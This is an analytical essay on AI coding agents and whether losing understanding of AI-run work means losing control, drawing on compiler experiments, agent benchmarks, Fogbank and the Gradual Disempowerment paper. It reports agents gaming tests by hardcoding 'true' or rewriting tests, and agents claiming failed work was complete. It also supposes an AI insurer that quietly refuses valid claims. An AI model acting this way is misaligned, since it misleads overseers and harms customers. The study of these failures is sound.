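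Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes an experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler themselves. They worked in parallel for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of almost $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust, and the compiler could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor.

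Compiling Linux was difficult because the agents couldn't divide the work. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files in Linux and Claude's compiler the rest. If the result ran, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the agents could narrow the search by giving some of those files back to GCC. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files, and nobody had to understand a fault to locate it. The agents had to search further to find pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

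Towards the end of the project, the agents' new features and fixes "frequently broke existing functionality", Carlini writes. He introduced stricter automatic tests to stop such changes, but he still couldn't remove all of the compiler's limitations, and he concluded that it had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do. For example, one piece of code needed to start Linux on a PC had to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took up more than 60, so the compiler passes that job to GCC.

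Regehr tested the compiler a month later, after seeing a report that it had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 from a similar tool, YARPGen. He reduced each failing program he found to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex agent to fix the bug and add a test for it. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new programs from each tool without finding another error, though he had half expected clumsy patches that would lead to chaos.

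Regehr doesn't know Rust and says he has no interest in understanding the compiler's code. He could still make it much more reliable because GCC and LLVM gave him trustworthy answers to compare against. But his tests cover only part of the C language, and he has no doubt that the compiler contains more bugs outside that part. The compiler also does little to make programs run faster, and he considers it of no practical use to people who work on production compilers.

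### What later models have managed

By the autumn, a much cheaper project had avoided some of these problems. Huang and colleagues used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to build a C compiler from scratch in 123.4 hours, for $44.38 in model charges. At first it handled 61 of 100 Csmith test programs correctly. Repairs raised this to 93. The other seven took too long to run, as they did when compiled with Clang, an established compiler. After a further revision, all 93 still passed.

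Agents in this project worked on separate copies of the code, and a supervising agent reviewed each change and added only those it approved to the accepted version. This was a single run, and the reported tests include the database program SQLite but not Linux, so the cost isn't directly comparable with Carlini's. The method didn't prevent all damage. On another program, which draws web graphics, one period of work fixed 39 failing test pages but broke five others. Running the same pages after each major revision revealed the damage.

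Agents do less well when nobody corrects them between tasks. In March, *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own code, and none completed every stage of any problem. In October, *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 73 features to build in two to ten stages, following how real projects had developed them. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, completed 49.3%. Damage to existing behaviour, which had troubled Carlini, was now rare. Only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked had broken something older.

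A larger problem was that agents built on their own mistakes. The researchers deliberately left failed stages in place and didn't tell the agents about them. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failure. In about 95% of the stages after a failure, they never noticed the earlier error.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks twice, starting once from human developers' changes and once from the agents' own. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes. Either the agents' code was hard to build on, or it contained errors that nobody had fixed. The disadvantage disappeared where the agents' changes had passed all the earlier tests, which suggests that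 unfixed errors were the cause.

Teams therefore have good reason to run every earlier test before accepting a change, and to fix failures before building further. Pan and colleagues followed only three changes in each program, most of them small, so they couldn't test whether a design gets worse over years. They also measured how well agents could continue the work, and people might find the same code much harder to follow.

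*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) used the longest tasks, giving agents 5 to 15 substantial requests in a row. Claude Opus 5.5, again the best model, passed 56.8% of the steps but got every step right in only 18.5% of its attempts. Getting every step right is a demanding standard, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each step would complete an eight-step task only 43% of the time. Models did worst when they had to build a program from a published specification and then update it for later versions, and none succeeded in more than 8.8% of attempts. This is evidence against extending Haldar's idea to large programs, because the agents made mistakes even with detailed specifications.

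In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Few failures came from running out of time. Agents often stopped when their own tests passed, but if they had misread the specification, their tests contained the same misreading. The engineer made this mistake with the sixth shipping test. In successful attempts, agents were more likely to compare their work with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

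### Scenarios that the agent can't see

One way to provide an independent check is to hide it from the agent that writes the code. The software company StrongDM does this in a project where people neither write nor review any code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, recalls that the project's agents soon found ways to pass ordinary tests without writing correct code. An agent could write a function that always returned "true" if a test expected that answer, or rewrite a test to match faulty code.

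StrongDM's team therefore writes scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase. Another AI model judges what fraction of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. The imitations also let the team test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

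The scenarios replace a person reading the code to check whether it meets users' needs. They work only if they cover those needs and the imitations behave like the real services. A shop with an accurate imitation of its courier's booking system might have discovered the battery rule before any parcel left the warehouse. But if an agent had built the imitation without knowing the rule, the scenarios would have passed.

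Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that a bad result at StrongDM is hard to trace to anyone responsible, because no person reviewed the code, wrote the tests or built the imitations. McCarthy doesn't report how often faults reach customers, so his account shows that a company can work this way but not how safe it is.

### Review by a second model

A second AI model can also review the code, as happened throughout the Bun rewrite. It can read every line of a large change, which few human colleagues would do carefully. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to tell the reviewing model exactly what the program should do. A second model could have found a bug in the next-day delivery code, but it would have had no more information about the batteries than the first.

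Ronacher's team divides the work between the model and a person. According to AI Engineer, the team's review tool can send clear bugs and broken rules back to the agent to fix. It also points out changes that need human judgement, such as adding an outside library, changing who may see certain data, or changing the structure of a live database. These notices don't stop anyone from merging the code, so the tool still depends on people paying attention to them.

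### Limits, handwritten designs and walkthroughs

Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, wants people to slow down. Willison quotes his advice to limit the code agents generate each day to what the team can properly review, and to write the architecture by hand. Zechner argues that people make mistakes too, but can't produce 20,000 lines in a few hours, so their mistakes accumulate more slowly. Willison agrees that teams need to balance speed against careful thought, but doubts that writing by hand is the best way to do it.

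A daily limit protects understanding only if people can properly review that much code, and careful review is slow. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner hid three bugs in about 100 lines of voting-machine software. Expert reviewers knew which lines to examine and spent about 20 hours on them in total. One reviewer found two of the bugs within 70 minutes, but nobody found the third.

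At that rate, it would take 400 hours to review 2,000 lines, the daily output that Willison imagines for one person with agents. Yee and Wagner chose bugs that an insider could exploit to influence an election, and most software doesn't need such close review. Still, reviewers will miss some serious faults even if the limit is based on what people can read comfortably.

AI-generated walkthroughs are meant to help people understand code faster. Nathan Baschez, whom Willison quotes, asks the AI for two versions of each plan: a technical one for the AI and an entertaining essay that gives him a feel for the idea. Willison has tried interactive explanations, and once had an image model turn the changes in a new version of his software into a comic strip, which he didn't think was good enough to publish. An accurate walkthrough can save someone from finding their own way through the code, if they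 work through it.

### Merging only what someone can explain

The strictest of these rules is to merge only code that somebody can explain. Willison used to follow it for production software. Lemmer-Webber quotes him as saying he wouldn't commit code if he "couldn't explain exactly what it does to somebody else". This rule requires understanding more directly than the other practices do, and it needs no special tools. Its weakness is that people have to keep applying it when they are busy and the agent has been right many times in a row.

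By May 2026, little more than a year after he stated the rule, Willison was following it less closely himself. He says he now reviews less because he treats agents like another team in a large company. If that team offers a service that resizes images, he reads the instructions, uses the service and looks at the code only when something goes wrong. He is still uneasy about treating an agent this way because, unlike a team, it has no professional reputation and can't be accountable for its work. He also sees a risk of "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to breaking a safety rule because nothing bad has happened yet. Each time an agent writes correct code he hasn't checked, he becomes more likely to trust it when he shouldn't.

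Lemmer-Webber thinks this drift is almost inevitable and compares it to a bobsled run. Programmers first use AI to complete their lines, then let it write the code while they review it, and finally stop reviewing. They use agents mainly for speed, and lose most of it if they review everything. This account is persuasive, but not every programmer has given in to the pressure. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) says he still wants to be able to explain the code he ships without asking an agent first. He lets agents run unattended on translations and experiments, where he can check the result or throw it away, but has had little success doing this with code he wants to keep.

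### A test oracle, a way to undo and separable parts

These methods work best when a team can tell whether a test's output is correct, undo changes, and separate the code into parts. Few of the methods need all three, but each is weaker without them.

Regehr checked results against two established compilers, and Huang and colleagues checked theirs against the original Fortran version of MESA. A reference like this, called an oracle, has to be independent of the guess it is checking, and an agent's own tests often are not. An oracle may also cover only part of the work. For example, the recorded shipping fees could be used to check the shop's old services but not a new one.

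Being able to undo a change limits the damage from a mistake that the oracle misses at first. Huang and colleagues' agents could reject a change and still have a working compiler, while Wang and colleagues' agents had to continue from whatever they had produced. A team that relies on undoing changes needs to keep an old version that is safe to run, and to delay anything it can't undo, such as deleting customers' data.

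When a program has separable parts, a team can find a fault without searching the whole program. The team can also undo a bad change more easily, because it can remove that change and keep the good ones. Carlini's 16 agents made little progress on Linux until he found a way to test its files in groups.

The shop's next-day delivery was a separate feature that the owner could switch off in minutes. But the shop had no oracle that could have shown that the feature was wrong before the launch. The owner found out when the courier sent back the parcels, and by then the shop owed its customers refunds.

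## Where other work resembles code and where it does not

The online shop's delivery mistake cost it some refunds. A hospital that has misread a year's scans can't correct its mistake so easily, and neither can a government whose new tax has closed small businesses. The third premise, that other work resembles code in the relevant ways, may therefore be true of only some occupations.

### Five conditions for managing without understanding

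Engineers can manage code they don't understand if they can check whether its output is correct, undo changes and separate its parts. They usually have two more advantages that workers in other fields often lack.

A program's source code is a complete written record of what the program does, because the computer follows those instructions. The shop's code didn't give the reason for the £8 fee, but anyone could read the fee there. In most other work, a written procedure only describes what people do, and it tends to leave out whatever they do from habit.

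Programmers also get quick feedback. The agents porting Bun got nearly all of its tests passing within two days, which would have been impossible if each test had taken a month to produce a result.

If an occupation meets these five conditions better than software does, people could probably manage it with even less understanding, so the software experience overstates the danger of losing understanding there. If it meets them less well, the software experience understates the danger, because programmers have coped with unfamiliar code partly thanks to help that these other workers don't have.

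| Work | Test oracle | Way to undo | Separable parts | Written record | Quick feedback | Software makes the worry look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Partial | Good | Partial | Good | Good | |
| Bookkeeping | Good for amounts | Good | Good | Good | Partial | Slightly too large |
| Insurance claims | Partial | Partial | Good | Partial | Partial | Too small |
| Medical diagnosis | Partial | Poor | Partial | Partial | Partial | Too small |
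| Drafting public policy | Poor | Poor | Poor | Partial | Poor | Much too small |

The ratings are rough, because each of these jobs includes easy cases and hard ones.

### Bookkeeping

Bookkeepers can check a company's books against outside records such as bank statements, and they have invoices and receipts for most transactions. According to the accounting firm GMA CPA, closing the books means making sure that they match the bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers. If an AI system records a payment of £540 as £450, a bookkeeper can find the mistake by checking the bank statement, even if nobody understands how the system works, and then correct it with a new entry.

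Accountants get feedback more slowly than programmers do. Many firms close their books once a month, and small errors can compound before then. AI may shorten the wait. MIT Sloan describes a study by Xie and Choi in which accountants who used AI software finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed. These accountants also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality, so they were still looking at the books.

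The bank statement is a much better check on amounts than on judgement. Suppose a firm buys a £1,200 laptop that should count as a cost of £400 a year for three years. If an AI system records it as a repair, the books still match the bank statement, but this year's profit is £800 too low. Books can also look consistent because entries are missing. In *FinBalance* (2026), a test of how well AI models reconcile accounts across several documents, Grok-4.3 did better on consistency partly because it submitted only 40% of the expected entries.

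As models improve, a growing share of their mistakes are ones that checking the arithmetic won't catch. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among the 12 strongest agents, misreading or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the failed attempts, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the other eight, the figures were 52% and 47%. Some agents built spreadsheets that scheduled a full month's salary for staff twice a month, an error that recalculation would not flag.

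The models of summer 2026 were also not reliable enough for a firm to use without somebody who could spot a mistake. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 160 tasks written by accounting experts. The best model met 56.4% of the experts' criteria on average, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right in all eight attempts.

If we judge routine bookkeeping by what happens in software, we will probably worry slightly too much about lost understanding. Accountants share rules and layouts, so they can take over a stranger's ledger more easily than programmers can take over a stranger's codebase. The bank statement also stays accurate even if everyone at the firm forgets how to keep books. But the worry is at least as serious as in software when accountants have to decide how to treat an unusual contract.

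### Insurance claims

The policy wording is enough to decide easy insurance claims. If a policy covers burst pipes up to £10,000, anyone can check a payment against it. Harder claims depend on whether the pipe burst suddenly or leaked for months. An assessor may judge this from the smell and the state of the floorboards, but write down only the conclusion, "gradual damage".

Insurance claims are mostly separate, so an insurer can correct one without disturbing the rest. But an AI system that applies a mistaken rule about leaks will make the same error in thousands of claims. The insurer can later pay a customer it wrongly refused, although by then the customer may have borrowed money for repairs or spent a winter with a ruined kitchen.

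The insurer may also never hear about most of its mistakes. Suppose its AI system decides 10,000 claims, wrongly refusing 200 and wrongly paying 200. If one in ten of the wrongly refused customers appeals, the insurer learns of 20 mistakes. The people it wrongly paid are unlikely to complain. It would do better to have skilled assessors decide 500 randomly chosen claims again. They would find about 20 mistakes in total, counting both kinds, and the insurer could estimate that 4% of its decisions were wrong.

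Checking a difficult insurance claim requires a skilled assessor, whereas a bank statement can be used to check accounts even if nobody can keep books any more. If AI decides every claim for ten years, the insurer may have few skilled assessors left. The evidence from software teams therefore understates the risk of losing understanding in this kind of work.

### Medical diagnosis

Doctors also rely on each other as a check, and their mistakes do more harm. A laboratory can confirm a suspected cancer from a tissue sample, but doctors don't usually take samples from people whose scans look clear, so a missed cancer can go unnoticed until it causes symptoms. For many illnesses, the best check available is a second doctor's opinion. If working with AI weakens doctors' unaided judgement, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests it might, their second opinions get worse too.

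A doctor can treat one patient without affecting the next, but has to consider the other organs when treating one. Medical notes rarely record everything the doctor noticed. Surgeons also can't undo some mistakes, such as removing a healthy organ.

Randomised trials give medicine a good way to manage without understanding. Doctors can safely prescribe a drug that nobody can fully explain if patients who took it in trials did better than patients who didn't. The Swedish breast-screening trial tested AI this way, but it needed a very large number of women, and the researchers had to wait for cancers that appeared between screenings. It also measured average results, so it can't show a radiologist whether the AI is right about a particular woman. The experience of software teams therefore understates the worry about losing understanding in diagnosis generally, but less so in narrow tasks that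 researchers have tested on this scale.

### Drafting public policy

Suppose a government asks an AI agent to draft a law that pays people to insulate their homes. The agent can check that the definitions are consistent and that every cross-reference points to an existing section. It can't run the law, as it could run code, to see whether builders raise their prices, landlords keep the money or badly insulated walls grow mould. Those effects would take several winters to appear, and fuel prices will have changed by then, so nobody can be sure what the law caused.

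People may also agree about the effects but disagree about whether the law was good, and no test oracle can settle that disagreement. For example, a homeowner with lower bills and a tenant with higher taxes could read the same report and reach opposite conclusions.

The software example greatly understates the risk of losing understanding in policy work. Parliament can repeal the law, but it can't take the insulation out of the walls or easily get the money back. The drafters can't consider the grant in isolation, because it may affect rents and therefore the cost of housing benefit. The full text of the law is public, but the bargains that produced it may exist only in the memories of the people who made them. Governments can try a scheme in one region first, much as the shop could release its code to 1% of customers, but they still have to wait through the winters to see the results.

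### Fogbank

The US government once had to relearn how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had already produced for years for use in some of its nuclear warheads. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 warhead and needed more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. The factory had closed in the 1990s, leaving only a small pilot plant.

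The NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant until then, and consider a substitute. The factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The pilot plant ran out of money after 2003 and later did only part of the planned work. The agency had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was sure it could again.

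In March 2007, it discovered problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. These problems cost $69 million, just over 2% of what the NNSA then expected to spend on the whole programme. Of that, $24 million went on keeping another plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

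TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a Los Alamos journal, explains that engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records. They cleaned the ingredients better than the original makers had, which removed an impurity the warhead needed. The original process had worked without anyone documenting, testing or controlling that impurity, so its makers probably didn't know that a later step depended on it.

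All five conditions were missing or weak:

- The written record was incomplete, and even a full account of what the first makers knew might have left out the impurity.
- Feedback came slowly, because the new factory opened late and the pilot plant did less than planned.
- The agency couldn't go back to the old process once the old factory had gone, although the Navy could keep its old warheads in service by replacing ageing parts.
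- The production steps were not separable, since better cleaning at one stage spoiled the result of another.
- The oracle was partial. Engineers could tell that a batch was unusable, but the programme had to certify warheads without underground nuclear tests, and in 2000 computer simulations were too weak to prove that a substitute would behave in the same way.

The NNSA disputes part of this story. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denies losing the recipe and says it faced the usual difficulties of starting a complex process, which the retirements made worse. A commentary from the Center blames poor planning and management at least as much as missing skills. GAO also directs most of its criticism at management. These explanations are compatible because the agency knew it had to relearn the process and then used up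 much of the time it had set aside for that.

Microsoft (2016) applied the story to software in its magazine for programmers, warning that knowledge of a project starts to fade as soon as the team disperses and that even expensive documentation can't record everything. Good records can still help a lot. Workers at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, now closed, documented every step of making the plutonium cores of warheads, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says its staff still use those records. The laboratory has also built an AI tool that searches more than two million weapons documents, after calculating that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue them all. But it has its own plutonium experts to interpret what the tool finds.

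Fogbank is good evidence that losing knowledge can be expensive outside software. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the knowledge left with retiring staff and no machine had taken over their work. The engineers who recovered the knowledge knew enough chemistry to trace the fault to an impurity. If AI had replaced chemists in general, the agency might have lost that ability along with the recipe.

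### Things that few people understand

Societies have always depended on things that few of their members understand, which is a serious argument against worrying about lost understanding. Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that no central authority could gather all the knowledge an economy uses. Much of it is local and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. People can still coordinate because prices give them the little information they need.

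Hayek uses tin as an example. If a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises, and a company that makes cans uses less of it. The company doesn't need to know which happened. Hayek compares such producers to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

He supports the argument with a remark by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead that civilization advances by increasing the number of "important operations which we can perform without thinking about them". Whitehead was writing about notation, in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). Anyone who knows algebra can turn x + y into y + x at a glance, without saying in words that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum. *A review of Alfred North Whitehead's "Introduction to Mathematics"* (2024) instead takes the remark as a prediction of automation.

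Whitehead then compares thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for "decisive moments". He wanted people to stop thinking about routine steps so that they could think harder when it mattered. Mathematicians who use a symbol without thinking can still stop and work out what it means, but people who have only ever asked a machine for the answer may not be able to do the same when they need to.

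The tin example depends on somebody knowing each part. The can maker doesn't know why tin is scarce, but people at the mine do. Hayek says decisions should be left to people who know the local circumstances. Understanding in the economy he describes is distributed, in the sense used for software teams.

Now suppose that AI agents run the mine, that nobody there understands the operation, and that the agents cut production because of a faulty sensor. The price of tin rises and can makers use less, as they should if tin were really scarce. If a person managed the mine, a puzzled buyer could call and learn that there was plenty of tin in the ground. Here the buyer can only ask the agents, which may repeat the mistake. Other agents might find the fault, but until it is found, the price will keep spreading the error through the market.

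Hayek's argument also adds to the worry about policy. He points out that statistics can't capture knowledge of particular times and places, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that matter. An AI system that drafts an insulation grant from national figures lacks this knowledge, just as his central planner does. It could do better by questioning thousands of builders and tenants, but only if they still knew their trades and homes well enough to answer.

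His stronger point is that no one understands some useful things as a whole. People stumbled on the price system, he writes, and use it without understanding it, as they do language. This is a good answer to the claim that a system is unsafe simply because nobody can explain it. But he also says that people built these institutions on habits that had already proved successful. People have tested language for thousands of years, and speakers usually notice quickly when others can't follow them. An insurer, by contrast, could replace its claims procedure overnight with one written by agents, and go for years without finding out whom it had wrongly refused.

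### Mechanised farming

One reader of the LessWrong post about Bun compared agents to the machines that took over farming and food transport. In theory, people could still do this work, but not on the scale or with the precision that modern life requires. The reader thought this dependence made society more fragile but left people in control of their goals and strategy.

Mechanized farming and AI coding both create dependence, because the efficiency that makes them attractive also makes them hard to give up. A country that harvests with machines can't go back to scythes in a bad year, because it has too few farm workers and too many people to feed. A firm is in a similar position if its agents have written ten times as much code as its engineers could maintain.

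Farming with tractors differs from coding with agents in who makes the decisions. A tractor replaces physical work, but the farmer still chooses what to plant, sees how it grows and can tell a poor harvest from a good one. Mechanics understand the tractor, and agronomists study the soil. Coding agents also make decisions that a request leaves open, such as who pays the leftover penny when a bill doesn't split evenly. Farming shows that people can keep directing the work when machines do most of the physical labour, as long as somebody still understands the crops and the machines. It is weaker evidence that they could do so if machines also took over the farmer's judgement.

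### The genome

Another reader, a biologist, thought tangled code might be an advantage. In *The Messiest Codebase in the Universe (so far)*, vigji describes the genome, an organism's complete set of DNA, as an ugly program full of duplicated and useless sections, with no explanatory comments. It works because evolution selects organisms by how well they survive and reproduce, however untidy their DNA is.

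The mess in a genome can even help species evolve. A mutation that gives a gene a new function may destroy an important old one. If the gene has been accidentally duplicated, one copy can change while the other keeps the original function. Organisms also have fairly independent parts, so a single change to how a fruit fly's genes are regulated can give it a second pair of wings.

vigji saw something similar in a business system of 500,000 lines that agents had written in a language vigji couldn't read. Duplicated code kept appearing and old modules lingered after their purpose had faded, yet adding features seemed to get easier. Programmers usually share one piece of code between many features to keep a program readable, which means that changing it can affect all of them. Separate copies avoid this. An agent that works quickly and has good tests can put up with more mess than a person could,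 so code that suits agents might look worse to people.

The comparison holds in that a system can work, and keep adapting, without being readable. Whether AI-written code gets easier to change is much less certain. vigji admits that the observation isn't scientific. In *Genie Tarpit*, the programmer Beck instead describes AI-generated code that appears to work but becomes harder to change until it collapses under its own complexity.

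Duplicates can also do more harm in a business than in a genome. Two copies of a gene can diverge without harm, but if a shop has five copies of its sales tax rule and an agent updates only four, some customers will pay the wrong tax.

Evolution also produces its successes through an enormous number of failures. vigji suggests releasing many versions of a program and keeping those that do best. A firm could test button colours this way, but it could not release versions of a payment system that lose customers' money. Unlike evolution, which has no goal, the firm would also have to choose a measure of "best" that matches its goal. An AI claims system selected for low costs might achieve them by refusing valid claims.

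The genome is also an example of how hard it is to repair something nobody fully understands. A person can live for decades without anyone knowing what most of their DNA does, but if one faulty gene makes them ill, finding a treatment may take decades.

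## Whether losing understanding means losing control

The last step of the argument is that people who do not understand a system lose control of it. The LessWrong post that applied gradual disempowerment to Bun took the idea from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper that reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that institutions will stop needing people, and much less on the risk that people will stop understanding institutions.

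### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It gives more weight to a less visible reason, which is that none of these systems can run without people's work and thought. Shops stock what people want because people have wages to spend, and employers pay those wages because they need workers. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to pay for labour for more than a century.

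Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". The paper's example of a government that needs its citizens less is the rentier state, which lives largely off oil or similar income. Its citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

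AI could end this need without disobeying anyone. If machines do the work, people lose their wages and have less money to influence what firms make. A government funded by taxes on AI profits and protected by AI police loses less by ignoring its citizens. In culture, ideas that ruined the people who held them used to die out with those people, but AI systems could keep spreading them.

Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. The losses also spread from one system to another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can lobby for laws that let them replace more, and a state that pays everyone an income to make up for lost wages gains power over them. In the milder outcome, people live well but have little say, while in the worse one they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems make more profitable use of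 the same resources.

The history in this argument is plausible, but it can't show how far the process would go. Even rentier states need some people to run them, so nobody has seen a state that needs none, as the paper acknowledges.

### The part that lost understanding plays

None of the paper's six main claims mentions people's understanding. Two mention human "cognition", but they mean the thinking that institutions need from people, much as they need people's labour. Kulveit's own summary, in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, is that society serves people mostly because they are useful to it.

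Losing understanding can weaken the tools that people use deliberately to keep control, such as votes and regulations. AI systems may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee. Markets may become too complicated for anyone to regulate sensibly, and citizens may need AI to explain laws that AI drafted. Officials who review an AI system's decision may have to rely on more AI to do it. Losing bargaining power is a separate problem, because it removes the reason that institutions had to serve people even when nobody was directing them.

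In this paper, people lose control mainly because employers and governments no longer need them. Losing understanding makes the decline harder to notice and reverse, but doesn't cause it. Even people who understood the AI economy perfectly might still be unable to stop their decline if no employer or government needed them. But if every firm still needed workers, people could strike or quit, even if nobody understood the economy.

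Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, gives the loss of understanding a larger role. Sahoo argues that institutions delegate to AI because people are slow, and that people's abilities then waste away, which makes it harder for them to resist. This is much closer to the argument from software.

### Control without understanding, and the reverse

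People control many things they could not build. A taxi passenger chooses the destination, notices if the car is going the wrong way, and can tell the driver to stop. Voters can dismiss a government over hospital waiting times without knowing how to run a hospital, and shareholders can replace a manager who knows far more about the business than they do.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes writing about losing control to AI for rarely defining control. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly reachable goals and then reach them reliably. By this definition, people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a shop owner who doesn't know how her website calculates shipping may still decide what customers pay.

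People can also understand a system without controlling it. The staff of a failing department store may know why customers are leaving but have no say over stock or prices. Duvenaud gives the example of English landowners before the Industrial Revolution. They had political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs building the new industries, but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

But the passenger, the voter and the shareholder all depend on other people's understanding. Examiners have tested the taxi driver, doctors can explain the waiting times, and accountants can read the company's books. These examples show that a person can control something without understanding it, but not that people could control something nobody understood.

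### What control requires

To control work that others do, a person must notice when something is wrong, judge what it is and how much it matters, be able to intervene, and be able to accept the consequences of intervening. The first three resemble the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that Chin and colleagues describe. They depend on understanding to different degrees.

| Requirement | How far it depends on understanding | What else can help |
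|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Little for a crash, a lot for a subtle error | Complaints, independent measurements |
| Judging it | Heavily | An expert who doesn't rely on the same system |
| Being able to intervene | Little for stopping the work, a lot for repairing it | An older version, a rival supplier, legal authority |
| Being able to afford to | Hardly at all | Savings, bargaining power, rules that also bind competitors |

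When people lose understanding, they mainly become less able to notice and judge problems. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people no longer being needed, which would mainly weaken their ability to intervene and to bear the consequences of intervening, because withdrawing their work wouldn't achieve much.

### The owner of an all-AI firm

Suppose a woman owns a home insurance company in which AI agents do everything, including deciding 50,000 claims a year. The company makes £2 million a year. Another AI system audits it every quarter and has never found a serious fault. The owner has no idea how the agents decide a claim.

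While all goes well, nobody can tell whether she is in control or just lucky, because the profits and audits would look the same either way. Then the agents begin refusing valid claims from elderly customers, who rarely appeal. She never told the agents to do this, but she did tell them to keep costs down. She watches profits most closely, and their rise gives her no reason to worry. The audit also passes, because the auditing system treats any refusal without an appeal as correct.

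She could discover the problem without learning the insurance trade. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing human overseers by sending them cases they ought to flag, and she could test her AI auditor the same way, by giving it 20 refused claims that an outside assessor considers valid. If it approves all 20 refusals, she knows she can't rely on it. The test works only because the assessor can recognise a valid claim.

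To judge how serious the problem is, she pays assessors £60 per claim to reassess 500 chosen at random. She can easily afford the £30,000. But if every assessor she can hire now forms an opinion by asking the same AI, she learns very little from the reassessment.

The insurer's owner can order the agents to pay valid claims, but she needs further independent checks to find out whether they obey. Having people decide every claim would cost £3 million, more than the company's whole profit. Suppose paying the valid claims costs £800,000 a year, which leaves her £1.2 million. She can afford that unless her rivals refuse the same kinds of claim and use the savings to undercut her. She could then understand the problem completely and still be unable to fix it alone, though a regulator could fix it by making every insurer pay.

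She therefore needs somebody who understands claims and doesn't depend on her agents, but she doesn't need to understand her firm in detail herself. She also needs competitors who can't profit from her honesty, and understanding can't give her that.

### Whether Bun's developers gained or lost power

In the comments under *Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study*, the first reader thought the developers had gained power by moving up a level, but doubted that this could go on forever. This reader accepted that the rewrite might be a step towards disempowerment, though only in the sense that the invention of the computer was.

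The second replied that such losses always look like local gains, and said the first had rejected the premise without answering the argument. A third thought competition kept the developers from stepping back.

The second reader is right that a team can gain power while people in general lose it. But if gains and losses both count as signs of disempowerment, no evidence could count against the claim that people are being disempowered. A more useful question is what Bun's team could still have reversed, and how hard that would have been.

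For about three months, between the merge in May and the official release in August, the team could have reversed nearly everything. Abandoning the port would have wasted only some weeks of work and the money spent on tokens. The team also released six weeks later than it had first promised, so it could evidently wait despite the competition.

Going back to Zig has become harder since August. The Zig code is still in the project's history, but the features and fixes the team has added since then exist only in Rust, and users would lose them until someone rewrote them in Zig.

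The team could also keep the Rust and try to understand it properly. If an engineer can read 200 lines an hour, the roughly 780,000 lines that Sumner counted in July would take 3,900 hours, or a little under five months for five people. Anthropic could pay for that. Keeping up afterwards would be harder. The automated account robobun made 15,800 changes in the month before the release, and reading them at five minutes each would occupy about eight people full time. To keep its understanding current, the team would have to slow the agents down or hire many more readers.

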